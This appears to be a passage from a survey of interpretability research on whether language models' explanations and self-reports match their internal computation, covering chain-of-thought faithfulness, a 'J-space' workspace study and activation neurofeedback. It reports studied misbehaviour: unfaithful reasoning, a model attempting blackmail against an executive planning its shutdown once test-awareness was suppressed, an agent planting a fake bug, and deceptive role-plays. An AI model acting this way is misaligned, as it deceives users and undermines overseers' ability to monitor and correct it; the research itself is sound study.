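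The researchers also traced two unfaithful chains of thought. In one, Haiku claimed to have computed the cosine of 23,423 with a calculator, which it did not have. Haiku cannot compute this cosine directly, and the graph contained no sign of a real calculation. In the other, the user claimed to have worked out the problem by hand and got 4. Haiku was going to multiply the cosine by 5 next, and it wrote a cosine that began with 0.8, which the graph showed came from dividing 4 by 5. When the researchers changed the user's answer, Haiku's reasoning arrived at the new one. A wrong suggestion about the square root did not change Haiku's square-root result.

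Most tests of chains of thought examine only text. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) paraphrased chains of thought or inserted mistakes into them, then checked whether the final answers changed. The answers depended heavily on the written reasoning in some tasks and very little in others. On most of the tasks, larger and more capable models produced less faithful reasoning.

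Other researchers plant a hint in the prompt and check whether the model reports using it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that chains of thought could systematically omit a feature of the prompt that had driven the answer. In 2025, Chen and colleagues extended this work to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. According to Eftekharizadeh's summary in *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), these models mentioned the hints they used in only a minority of cases.

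A test of whether a model's chain of thought discloses a hint has to establish that the hint affected the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, for instance, counted only questions on which the model switched to the hinted answer, then had another language model judge whether the chain mentioned the hint. This method measures only one kind of omission, the failure to mention a hint.

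*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews later studies, whose results are mixed. One study found three reasoning models substantially more faithful than comparable models not trained to reason, but it tested only hints that encourage a model to agree with the user. Another found frequent unfaithfulness in ordinary prompts with no planted hints. The review also distinguishes faithfulness from monitorability, which is roughly how well someone can oversee a model by reading its reasoning. A model can appear faithful and still be hard to monitor because its reasoning leaves out key factors.

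Hint tests are also becoming less useful. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang et al., 2026) points out that newer models fall for hints less often, which leaves fewer cases to examine. It quotes Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which said the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". In October 2026, *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He et al., 2026) still described existing methods as poor at explaining how unfaithfulness develops. Its method translates the model's computation into words, layer by layer, as the model writes each token, and trains a classifier on these descriptions to detect unfaithful reasoning. Developers have therefore had little basis for vouching for chains of thought, although a lack of good tests doesn't show that they are unreliable.

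### Looking for the stated reasons in the activations

Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2026), in *NeuroFaith*, check explanations against activations on a larger scale. The model answers a question and then explains its answer. A second language model lists the concepts that the explanation cites, and the researchers test whether each concept played a part in the first model's computation. If the explanation cites $p$ concepts, its score is

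$$F = \frac{\text{number of cited concepts that pass the test}}{p}$$

One set of questions requires two steps of reasoning, such as "What is the home country of the director of *Persona*?" If the explanation mentions Ingmar Bergman, the researchers look for Bergman in the activations behind the answer, using a method that translates activations into words. They tested three sizes of Gemma 2 and one Mistral model. When the answer was right, between 48% and 69% of explanations passed this check, and the larger Gemma models did better than the smaller ones. When the answer was wrong, between 33% and 60% passed.

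These figures are hard to interpret because the answer may not depend on Bergman even when the method finds him in the activations, and the translation may miss him when he is there. Even when the models answered correctly, the method found the correct intermediate name only 48% to 65% of the time. Bhan and colleagues suggest that models sometimes go straight from the film to the country.

Their other test is stronger because it changes the models' activations. The models sorted news articles or legal documents into categories, and the researchers removed a concept cited in the model's explanation to see whether the chosen category became less likely. Larger models were not always more faithful. For correct answers, average scores ranged from 53% for the largest Gemma model on legal documents to 96% for the middle one on news.

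The score does not penalize omissions, so an explanation that correctly cites two minor causes but leaves out the main one gets a perfect score. A model that never mentioned a decisive hint could therefore score very well. Hint tests detect this omission but do not check the reasons the model gives.

### A reset that reset nothing

Models also report states, such as being confident or stuck. *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (Szeider, 2026) tested whether such reports stay the same when the wording around a task changes but the task does not. Four models had to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt, each time for a new reason. With each action, they had to rate their current state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress).

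In some runs, the models could use a tool that supposedly reset their internal processing and relieved "strain", but had no effect on the task. In other runs, they had a tool that only reported that the system was working normally. The table gives the average change in the rating from one tool call to the next.

| Model | After the "reset" tool | After the neutral tool |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
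| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

GPT-5.1 had little room to improve because its ratings were already low, at about 2. The models chose when to reset, so part of the fall could be unusually high ratings returning to normal. But they also chose when to use the neutral tool, and the ratings fell less after they did.

The tool's description was enough to produce the effect even when the tool gave a neutral reply. Szeider also told the models to rate only their progress on the task and to treat words like "strain" as cosmetic. The ratings of Gemini and Grok still fell after a reset, while Claude stopped using the tool.

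The ratings may still have been truthful. Szeider compares the reset to a sugar pill. A patient who takes one may feel less pain and report it truthfully. Similarly, reading about a reset may have changed something in the model, and the ratings may have reflected that change. The experiment cannot distinguish this from an unfaithful report. Either way, the ratings don't indicate how the task is going, since none of the 200 runs succeeded.

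### Explanations that help people predict a model

Mayne and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion by asking whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do next. For example, a model judges whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. An observer, which is another language model, then guesses how the first model will judge a similar patient who differs in one or two details. It guesses once with the explanation and once without. If $A_0$ is the observers' accuracy without explanations and $A_1$ their accuracy with them, the score is

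$$\frac{A_1 - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

This score is the share of the possible improvement in accuracy that the explanations produce. If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the score is 10/30, or a third.

The researchers tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of cases about health, business and ethics. Every model's explanations helped, with scores from 11% to 36.5%. The scores could not have reached 100%, because models do not always answer the same question the same way. But for one version of Gemma 3, the highest possible score was still 91%, and its explanations scored only 35%.

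Between 5% and 15% of explanations were so misleading that all five observers guessed wrong. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men when it could have swerved and killed four women. Its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. But when the researchers swapped the men and the women, GPT-5.2 made the car swerve, which again killed the men.

In another test, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer.

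| Model family | Score with its own explanations | Score with another family's explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, models explained their own answers better than an outside model did, even when the outside model was stronger. The advantage was small, since an outside model's explanation provided between 88% and 95% of the benefit. Most of what the observers learned was therefore available to anyone who saw the question and the answer.

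Mayne and colleagues take the remaining advantage as evidence of privileged access, but a model may instead explain an answer by working through the question again and weighing the evidence in its usual way. Its explanation would then fit its later answers better than an outsider's would, even if the model used nothing from the computation that produced the first answer. We can't determine from better predictions alone which of these happened.

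### Why prediction and mechanism come apart

A false description of a mechanism can still predict behaviour. Anyone who believed Haiku's account of carrying the 1 would correctly predict that it answers 95. The account could even fit some mistakes, because failing to carry the 1 gives 85, and so does estimating the sum's size ten too low. The two mechanisms could produce different mistakes on sums like 32 + 43, where there is nothing to carry but the estimate can still be wrong.

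A description can also be faithful but predict very little. "The sum is near 92 and ends in 5" accurately describes one calculation, but it doesn't help predict any other sum.

An explanation that accurately predicts the model's behavior is enough for a doctor who wants to know whether a patient's age would change the model's diagnosis, but an engineer trying to repair the model's arithmetic needs one that describes the mechanism. Minsky expected our models of ourselves to be useful without being accurate about how we work, and Mayne and colleagues' results are compatible with this also being true of language models.

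### Three ways to use a self-report

Researchers can treat a self-report as behaviour that needs explaining and ask what made Haiku write "carried the 1", whether or not the statement is true. Lindsey and colleagues answer that the model had learned to imitate written explanations.

Researchers can also treat Haiku's report that it carries a 1 as a hypothesis. If the report is true, some part of Haiku's activations should represent the carry, and changing that part should change the tens digit. Even a false report can be useful, because it gives researchers something to look for.

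Finally, they can treat a report as a measurement, like a thermometer reading, and rely on it without examining the model's internals. They first need to check it under conditions like those in which they will use it. Mayne and colleagues' results might justify using explanations to improve predictions on average for similar cases, but not trusting any single explanation of a medical decision, because even the best models mislead every observer about one time in 17. Szeider recommends that developers who rely on a model's stated confidence show the model a meaningless message, such as "calibration complete", and see whether the stated confidence changes.

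It seems best to treat a report as a hypothesis until it has passed such checks. But almost any change to a model's activations affects its output somehow, so an intervention can appear to confirm a false hypothesis.

### What would count against a claim of faithfulness

Eftekharizadeh proposes a standard for such interventions and applies it to explanations that models give after answering. Multiple-choice questions were given an added sentence in which an expert endorsed a wrong option. This sentence made three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters 64 to 68 percentage points more likely to choose that option. When asked why, they credited the expert in 1.75%, 0.43% and 6.43% of cases. The explanations stopped after 48 tokens, so longer ones might have mentioned the expert more often.

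When an explanation doesn't mention the expert, the process that writes it may never use the information about the expert's opinion, or may use it without naming it. To investigate, Eftekharizadeh copied activations from the run that produced the answer into the run that produced the explanation. This shifted the model's output by 0.194 on the scale used. Activations from a run in which the expert had endorsed a different option shifted it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another run, regardless of the expert's opinion in that run, so the first shift is weak evidence that the explanation draws on the original cause.

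The main test looked for a direction in the activations that encodes which option the expert endorsed. Such a direction was easy to find, and it recovered the information almost perfectly ($R^2$ between 0.94 and 0.97). Eftekharizadeh then erased it and measured the effect on the explanation. For comparison, the same procedure produced a control direction from data with scrambled labels, which therefore carried no information about the expert's choice. If $\theta$ is the effect of erasing the real direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of erasing the control, the ratio

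$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

is the share of the effect that has nothing to do with the expert's choice. A claim passes only if $R$ is below 0.5 with a margin for statistical error, a threshold fixed before the final data came in.

In Llama-3.2-3B, erasing the real direction had a clear but tiny effect, about 0.28% of the effect of changing the expert's opinion in the prompt. This was much larger than the effect of erasing a random direction, the comparison many researchers would have made. But erasing the scrambled direction produced 61% to 76% of the real direction's effect, so the claim failed. It also failed in the other two models. In a fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, the claim passed on one measure, but the real edits were roughly three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which might explain the difference.

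Failing this standard means only that the experiment did not establish the link. The explanation might still depend on the information in another form or elsewhere in the network. The experiment also changed two things at once, because an expert who endorses a different option also disagrees with the answer the model is explaining.

The standard helps to separate two claims. Suppose a model says, "I chose B because the expert recommended it." The first claim is that the recommendation caused the answer, which is false if the model would have chosen B without it. The second, stronger claim is that the model has access to this cause, since it could also have guessed correctly, as an outsider might. This claim requires evidence that changing the model's stored information about the recommendation changes its explanation, and clearly more than an equally large edit that leaves that information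 unchanged.

We could test Haiku's "carried the 1" in a similar way. We would look for activations that distinguish sums with a carry from sums without one, then replace the "carry" pattern with the "no carry" pattern while the model adds 36 and 59. If the answer dropped to 85, and a scrambled edit of the same size left it at 95, we would have some reason to take the model's explanation more seriously. If the answer stayed at 95 even after we removed every trace of the carry we could find, the explanation would be very hard to defend.

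## Experiments on what a language model can report and hold in mind

When Claude 3.5 Haiku explained how it had added 36 and 59, it did not mention its estimate that the sum was near 92. Perhaps it could not put the estimate into words, or perhaps it could have but gave the schoolbook method instead. To find out, researchers need to know which internal states a model can report when asked.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) investigated this in newer Anthropic models. They took their predictions from global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed in 1988. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped to develop the theory, describe it in a commentary on the research, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* The theory holds that the brain's specialised processors, for tasks such as recognising faces and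 keeping one's balance, work largely in isolation. A piece of information becomes conscious, in Block's access sense, when a shared workspace broadcasts it to all of them. Some of these processors produce speech, so people can talk about what is in the workspace. The workspace has little room, so contents compete for it, and entry is sudden. About a quarter of a second after someone sees a faint image, brain activity either spreads widely and sustains itself, which researchers call ignition, or dies away.

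If a language model has something similar, it should reason silently with the same states it can report, and it should do most of its routine processing without them. Gurnee and colleagues therefore looked for states that a model can report, then tested whether those states had the other properties.

### The Jacobian lens

Their method, the Jacobian lens, starts from a small change to one activation. Let $h_{\ell,t}$ be the vector after layer $\ell$ at token $t$. If a researcher nudges it, the nudge passes through the remaining layers and changes the final vector at that token. Through attention, it also changes the final vectors at later tokens. For a small nudge, the change at token $t'$ is roughly proportional to the nudge:

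$$\Delta h_{\text{final},t'} \approx \frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\,\Delta h_{\ell,t}$$

The fraction is a Jacobian, a table of numbers that gives the effect of each number in the earlier vector on each number in the later one. Gurnee and colleagues computed it for every token and every token after it, in a thousand passages of text like the text that models learn from. They then averaged the results to get one table for each layer:

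$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{prompt}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

The last step turns this into words. A language model ends its computation by multiplying its final vector by a matrix $W_U$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a score. The lens does the same with an activation from an earlier layer, after using $J_\ell$ to translate it:

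$$\text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

"Norm" rescales the vector as the model would, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities. The result is a ranked list of the words that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later.

Averaging over many passages separates what a state represents from how the model is using it in any one passage. If a model is working out 3² − 2, strengthening its representation of nine might mostly make it more likely to say "seven", because it is about to subtract 2. In a passage about cats, the same change might favour "lives". Over a thousand passages, these effects should largely cancel out, leaving the tendency to say "nine" when there is a reason to.

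An older method, the logit lens, leaves out $J_\ell$ and reads an intermediate vector as if it were the final one. It finds much of the same content in later layers but mostly produces nonsense in earlier ones. Another method, the tuned lens, learns to predict the model's output, so it tends to show the answer and miss the intermediate steps that lead to it.

### Defining J-space

The matrix $W_U J_\ell$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary. Each row is a J-lens vector, the direction in the activations that disposes the model to say that token. There are more of these vectors than an activation has dimensions, so a combination of enough of them could produce almost any activation. J-space contains only what a few of them can produce:

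$$x = a_1 v_1 + a_2 v_2 + \dots + a_k v_k, \qquad a_i \ge 0$$

The $v_i$ can be any $k$ J-lens vectors, and $k is usually no more than 25. Gurnee and colleagues call the choice of $k$ somewhat arbitrary, but they found that about 25 vectors were typically active at once. An activation's J-space component is the point in J-space nearest to it, and the rest of the activation is outside J-space. The component accounted for at most about a tenth of the variance in the activations.

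Gurnee and colleagues ran most of their tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its J-space had meaningful contents only in a middle band of layers, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. The lens showed little but noise in earlier layers and mostly the next token in later ones.

### Reporting a thought

The researchers asked Sonnet to think of a sport and then name it. Just before Sonnet answered "soccer", the lens showed that word. The researchers swapped soccer for rugby by measuring how much of each word's vector the activation contained and exchanging the two amounts. The model then answered "rugby". Across 14 categories, such swaps put the new word among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

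We would expect some effect like this, because the researchers built the lens out of directions that make the model say words. So they also derived a vector for each concept without the lens, from the model's activations when it was about to answer a request such as "Tell me about rugby". Only 6 to 7% of this vector's variance was in J-space. They scaled the parts inside and outside J-space to the same size and repeated the swaps with each. The swaps worked in 59% of trials with the J-space part and 5% with the rest. That 5% fell to zero when they held the relevant J-space contents fixed, so the rest of the vector had worked only by putting the concept back into J-space.

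They also adapted concept injection from earlier work on introspection in language models. In this method, researchers add a concept to a model's activations and ask the model what it detects. They told Sonnet that someone might have implanted a thought, and added a vector, such as the one for "lightning", while it read the message. They then started its reply with a claim that it had detected a thought and looked at which word came next. Without an injection, the most likely word was "elephant", which the lens had already shown while the model was reading the question. With an injection, the model named the injected concept in most trials. It did not say "lightning" earlier in its reply, so the vector does more than push the model to say the word immediately.

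Someone who read only the conversation could not have guessed "lightning", so these reports pass the outsider test that Haiku's account of addition failed. But because the researchers wrote the claim of detection themselves, the experiment shows that Sonnet can identify an injected concept and leaves open whether it would notice one without help. When asked about its thoughts, Sonnet may name whichever concept is most active without representing that anything unusual has happened.

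The report also depends on attention. Attention heads move information between tokens, and about 1% of those in the middle layers are especially good at carrying J-space content. When the researchers disabled them, the rate at which Sonnet named the injected concept fell from 54% to 9%. Disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads did not reduce it.

### Holding something in mind

Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence about a painting hanging crookedly on a wall. In the middle of "crookedly", the lens showed "orange" and sometimes "lemon", along with words for the mental act, such as "thinking" and "imagery". When Sonnet had to work out 3² − 2 instead, the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

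These concepts almost never appeared in J-space unless the prompt mentioned them. A bare mention was enough in most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on the concept added only a little. Most of the effect could therefore be priming, as when the smell of oranges makes someone think of oranges. There is better evidence that the model can suppress a concept, because concepts described in the prompt as irrelevant to the task appeared much less often than those merely mentioned.

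Telling models not to think about something did not work; the concept appeared about as often as when the prompt only mentioned it. People have a similar problem when told not to think of a white bear. In a further experiment with 40 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, the forbidden concept became one of the lens's top five words at some point in nearly every trial, even though the models copied their sentence perfectly.

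Words beginning with "fail" appeared alongside the forbidden concept, reaching the top five in 93% of trials, and "damn" reached it in 82%. In the base model, before the training that turns it into an assistant, the figures were 17% and 30%. Neither appeared when the prompt asked the model to think about the concept. The assistant may be registering its own failure, but Gurnee and colleagues call this interpretation speculative, because the words could be a response to the instruction. One test would be to collect enough trials in which the model suppressed the thought and see whether "damn" appeared in those too.

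The researchers also compared control inside and outside J-space. They showed Sonnet JavaScript code and told it to imagine the code was in Python. They looked for the word "python" in J-space, and used a probe to measure how far the rest of the activations resembled those for real Python code. They did the same for verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, with 24 examples of each.

The instruction typically strengthened the imagined property's name in J-space by several standard deviations, but it moved the probe by no more than about one. Real examples of the property moved the probe by three to six standard deviations, but did not always put the property's name into J-space. For instance, a past-tense sentence moved the tense probe by six standard deviations, while the word "past" ranked far down the lens's list.

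Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, concludes that Claude has trouble modulating patterns outside J-space. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because Sonnet had no reason to misread the code and no feedback on whether it had. Similarly, someone told to imagine that a red apple is green still sees a red apple, and she would not follow the instruction any better if she stopped seeing red. A model that receives a score for changing its activations might be better at modulating these patterns.

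### Reasoning with unspoken steps

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal and then recall how many legs it has. The lens showed "spider", a word that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 such questions, swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

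Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier than swapping the numbers, so the model seems to use the animal to find the number. If the animal swap had changed the answer directly, because the vector for "spider" included a little of the vector for "8", both swaps should have taken effect at the same layers.

As with verbal report, Gurnee and colleagues derived vectors for the unspoken steps without using the lens. Swapping only the J-space part of these vectors changed the answer in 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the rest, which made up most of the variance, changed it in 28%, but in only 6% when the researchers held the relevant J-space contents fixed. So much of this kind of reasoning depends on states that Sonnet can report, as global workspace theory would predict.

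The theory also predicts that many processes can use the same content. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", that single change led the model to give China's capital, language and continent. But in a larger test with 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, only 76 of 192 swaps worked at normal strength and 101 at double strength. At normal strength, 42 of 48 swaps between countries worked, and none of the 48 between number words did. Swaps failed most often for concepts that were barely present in J-space before the swap. Models may handle small numbers outside J-space, or may represent them in a form the lens does not detect.

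### What a model can do without J-space

To see which tasks don't depend on J-space, the researchers gave Sonnet passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in J-space. When asked which language a passage was in, Sonnet said French. When asked for a famous author in that language, it named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could tell when someone had inserted a French sentence. Without the swap, "Spanish" is in J-space during all these tasks, but the model uses it only for some of them.

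In other tasks, the information did not enter J-space until the model had to report it. To continue a text with lines of a fixed width, Sonnet has to track how long each line is. It broke the lines at about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties made no difference. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers appeared in the lens and Sonnet answered "46". The same swap now changed its answer to "65". When they asked for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from F to S.

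In a broader test, Gurnee and colleagues suppressed J-space as a whole on 14 tasks. At every token, in a range of layers, they removed the ten most active J-lens vectors. They spared the vectors for words the model was already likely to say next, so that the procedure would impair its reasoning rather than just stop it from answering.

Even the strongest suppression of J-space hardly affected Sonnet's ability to judge whether a text was positive or negative, answer multiple-choice questions, recognise grammatical sentences or find an answer in a passage. But its accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. It also became worse than an intact Haiku 4.5 at summarising, translating, completing analogies, decoding simple ciphers and writing sonnets. On school maths problems, suppressing J-space did much less damage when Sonnet could write out its steps. The researchers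 think the written steps replaced steps it would otherwise have had to hold in J-space.

Suppressing J-space also changed how Sonnet described experience. When asked to narrate its stream of consciousness, it still wrote fluently, but more flatly and mechanically. The same happened when it described how a person feels on opening a letter from someone they have not heard from in years. J-space therefore seems to contribute to vivid language about anyone's experience, so the result gives little reason to think that Sonnet was reporting its own experiences.

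These results divide tasks roughly into flexible ones that need J-space and automatic ones that do not, but Gurnee and colleagues say they can't tell in advance whether a task will need it. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things Claude can do without J-space. Yet Sonnet also fell below Haiku's level on TriviaQA, a test in which models answer general knowledge questions in their own words. Perhaps it is easier to recognise the right answer in a list than to produce it. Gurnee and colleagues suggest defining automatic tasks as those that do not need J-space, but then the claim that automatic tasks bypass J-space would be true by definition.

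### Changing what a model does by changing what it would say

If a model's reportable states affect its behaviour, removing one of them should change what the model does. In one scenario, Sonnet worked as an email assistant and discovered that an executive who planned to shut it down was having an affair. While it read the emails, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional". When the researchers removed these and similar words from J-space, the share of runs in which Sonnet explicitly called the situation a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs instead of none. In most runs it still refused on ethical grounds, so its suspicion only partly explained why it had not attempted blackmail before.

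J-space can also help a model avoid an obvious response. A sentence about croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower implies France without naming it. When the researchers removed "France" from the earlier layers of J-space, Sonnet could still name the country the sentence described. But when it had to name a country the sentence did not describe, it was about five times as likely to say France. Removing a different country had a much smaller effect.

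In these experiments, the researchers edited activations directly. They also tried to change J-space by changing what a model would say if someone interrupted it, a method they call counterfactual reflection training. They stopped Haiku 4.5 partway through each of ten thousand tasks and asked it a question, such as what the most honest thing to do would be. Haiku answered with the help of 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how the company wants Claude to behave. The researchers then trained Haiku to give the same answers without the principles in its prompt. The training did not reward or correct anything Haiku did in the tasks themselves.

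They tested the trained model without interrupting it. One test used 27 transcripts in which an AI agent had looked for a software bug, failed to find one and planted a fake one. Haiku had to summarise the agent's progress as if it were the agent. The other test used 100 role-plays with hidden instructions to mislead the user, for example by exaggerating legal risks to charge higher fees. Another language model graded the answers from 0 (openly honest) to 1 (fully deceptive). The researchers repeated both tests after removing words about ethics and reflection from J-space.

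| | Planted bug | Deceptive role |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| After training | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Before training, words removed | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| After training, words removed | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Haiku became much more honest in both tests, although nobody asked it to reflect and it wrote no reflections. In the test with the planted bug, removing the words undid nearly all of the improvement and had no effect on the untrained model, which is good evidence that the new J-space contents caused the improvement. The evidence from the role-plays is weaker, because removing the words made the untrained model more deceptive too. The trained model still scored 0.25 lower for deception than the untrained one, compared with 0.33 lower with J-space intact. Most of that improvement must have come from other J-space contents or from changes that the lens doesn't detect.

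So what a model is disposed to say about a situation can influence what it does there, even if it says nothing. Words like "honest" in J-space seem to act as signals to the rest of the network, much as "Go that way!" does for Minsky's walker. But the researchers' training put the signal there, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can choose the right signal for itself when it needs one.

### How closely J-space resembles the brain's workspace

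Dehaene and Naccache call the research a landmark. In their view, a conscious machine needs information that is available throughout the system and an ability to monitor itself. They think J-space provides the first, and that words like "damn" are preliminary signs of the second. They also list several differences from the brain.

Dehaene and Naccache's main doubt was about ignition, because the first version of the research did not show that contents enter J-space all at once. Gurnee and colleagues then tested this by replacing a word in a sentence with a mixture of two countries. In the early layers, the activations reflected the proportions of the mixture. From about the layer where J-space begins, the activations were close to those for one country or the other, and switched sharply as the proportions changed. Dehaene and Naccache welcome this result but still say that ignition has not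 been fully demonstrated.

J-space held only about six unrelated words at a time, and only one or two in any single layer. It has 25 active vectors, far more than the three or four items that people can usually keep in working memory, but many of the vectors may belong to the same idea. When Sonnet read a list of animals, most of the animals on the list soon appeared in J-space, including ones Sonnet had not read yet, so it was probably representing the category.

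The architectures differ more clearly. Global workspace theory predicts specialised processors and dedicated workspace neurons with long-range connections. A transformer has no obvious separate processors, and J-space uses the same units as the rest of the model. Loops of activity sustain a thought in the brain, whereas information passes through a transformer's layers in one direction. The transformer's only loop runs through the tokens it writes and reads back, which carry far less information than its activations. Dehaene and Naccache add that Claude has no body and no lasting memory of its conversations.

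Their commentary is not an independent check. They discussed the research with Jack Lindsey, who supervised it, while it was in progress, and some experiments came from their suggestions. They also have a stake in a theory that the results appear to support. Anthropic has released its code and a demonstration on models that anyone can download, so other researchers can test whether the findings hold outside Claude.

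Dehaene and Naccache also recommend tests already used on people and animals. In one, the subject must connect two events separated by a delay, which seems to require awareness in humans. Lindsey suggested a version for Claude in which every sequence that starts with "violin" ends with "river". In preliminary results, suppressing J-space impairs the model's prediction when other words separate "violin" and "river", but not when "river" directly follows "violin".

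### What stays outside J-space

Most of the processing in these models seems to happen outside J-space. The J-space component makes up less than a tenth of the variance, but this is weak evidence because a small signal can have large effects. Gurnee and colleagues also used a dictionary of features, similar to the one earlier researchers used to trace Haiku's addition. After excluding features that just produce the next word, they found that at most about 15% of the rest were closely aligned with J-space. Many of those outside it did routine bookkeeping, such as marking the first digit of a page range in a citation.

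J-space matches what a model can report only approximately. The lens can find only concepts named by a single token, so it shows "blackmail" as "black". It lists words without showing how they are related, and the researchers cannot make sense of some of the lists. An experimental extension can find longer words such as "photosynthesis", but Gurnee and colleagues expect that the lens still misses part of what a model can report.

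Information outside J-space can also become reportable. When the researchers asked about the length of a line, the model reported the result of its counting, but nothing in the experiment suggests that it could also have reported how it counted.

The difference between results and methods is clearest in arithmetic. When Sonnet works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the lens shows 21, then 42, then 49. Swapping 21 for 63 makes the model answer 133, and swapping 42 for 63 makes it answer 70, so it uses these intermediate results. The word "doubled" also appears, and swapping it for "tripled" also gives 70. Sonnet may therefore be able to report truthfully that it doubled 21. But swapping the 4 or the 17 has almost no effect, which suggests that the first addition happens outside J-space and only its result enters. If someone asked Sonnet how it got 21, it would probably have to work out a plausible answer,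 as Haiku seems to have done when it said it carried the 1.

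## Experiments on whether a language model can control its activations from a score alone

Claude Sonnet 4.5 could bring oranges into its J-space because researchers told it to think about citrus fruits. People in decoded neurofeedback aren't told what to think about, but they still learn to enlarge the disc that shows their score. Several groups have run similar experiments on language models, using a label or number computed from the model's activations instead of a disc. A model that could raise the number without being told what it measures would have found a signal that controls part of itself. Minsky said little about how a mind finds such signals.

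### Labels from the model's own activations

Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control*, turned neurofeedback into a conversation. The model sees up to 256 sentences about morally good or bad acts, each followed by a label of 0 or 1. The prompt says that the label scores "the activation of your brain". To compute it, the researchers average the model's activations over the sentence at one layer, which gives a vector $\bar h$, and measure how far this vector extends along a chosen direction $w$:

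$$a = w^\top \bar h$$

The label is 1 if $a$ is above the median and 0 if it is below. The examples therefore define the direction, although the prompt never describes it.

One direction came from a probe trained to tell good acts from bad ones, so it had a clear meaning. The others were principal components, which are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them from sentence to sentence. Most of these have no obvious meaning.

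The models had three tasks. In the reporting task, they predicted the label of a new sentence. In "explicit control", they wrote a sentence that should produce a given label. In "implicit control", the researchers filled in the reply with a randomly chosen sentence, so a model could only change how it processed those words.

Li and colleagues tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. The models' reports improved with more examples but were much less accurate than a simple classifier with full access to the activations. Reports were best for the moral direction, followed by the components with the most variation, and control followed roughly the same order. When Llama-3.1-70B wrote its own sentences, it could sometimes push its activations along the moral direction beyond their usual range. Implicit control was much weaker, and close to zero in early layers.

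The researchers also compared how much a prompt moved its target component with how much it moved all the components on average. The target moved more than average for the components they tested up to the 32nd, but less than average for the 128th and 512th. They infer that models can control somewhere between 32 and 128 dimensions of a space that has thousands. But prompts aimed at an early component usually moved it less than prompts aimed at something else did, which is odd if the model had located that component.

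### The objection

Suppose that label 1 follows "Helping others in need is a kind act" and label 0 follows a sentence that excuses deceit. Any reader can guess that label 1 goes with kindness and write another kind sentence. If a model does this, its activations shift because of the words it writes. Aoki and colleagues call this the trivial mechanism and contrast it with a metacognitive mechanism, in which the model uses internal information about the direction. The experiment with freely written sentences cannot distinguish between these mechanisms.

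Aoki and colleagues think implicit control has the same problem. A model that has to imitate label 1 may plan a kind sentence, and traces of that plan may remain in its activations while it processes the sentence the researchers supplied. In either task, the moral direction doesn't meet their strict definition of privileged access, because an observer could infer it from the text.

This objection is about how the model finds its target, so it doesn't show that the model lacks control. A model that plans a kind sentence changes its activations, much as the patients who thought about Marilyn Monroe changed the firing of their neurons. The model uses a familiar signal with a predictable effect, which may be all that steering requires. But the experiment gives no evidence that the model used its own activations to find that signal.

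The objection looks weaker for principal components, because a reader would struggle to say what they measure. Still, each label depends on its sentence, so the examples could contain an unnamed pattern in the wording that a model can continue.

### One sentence, fifty times

Aoki and colleagues redesigned the experiment to remove such patterns. They told the model to repeat the same sentence on every turn and to maximise a score whose criteria they kept secret. A probe used the model's activations, averaged over the sentence, to estimate the probability that the sentence was, for example, positive in tone. The score was that probability as a whole number from 0 to 100. Each session had 50 turns.

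The words are the same each time, but the activations can vary because attention brings in information from the rest of the conversation, including earlier scores. Someone reading the text sees only a repeated sentence and a column of numbers, and cannot tell what the probe measures. The model could in principle connect its activations on earlier turns with the scores that followed them.

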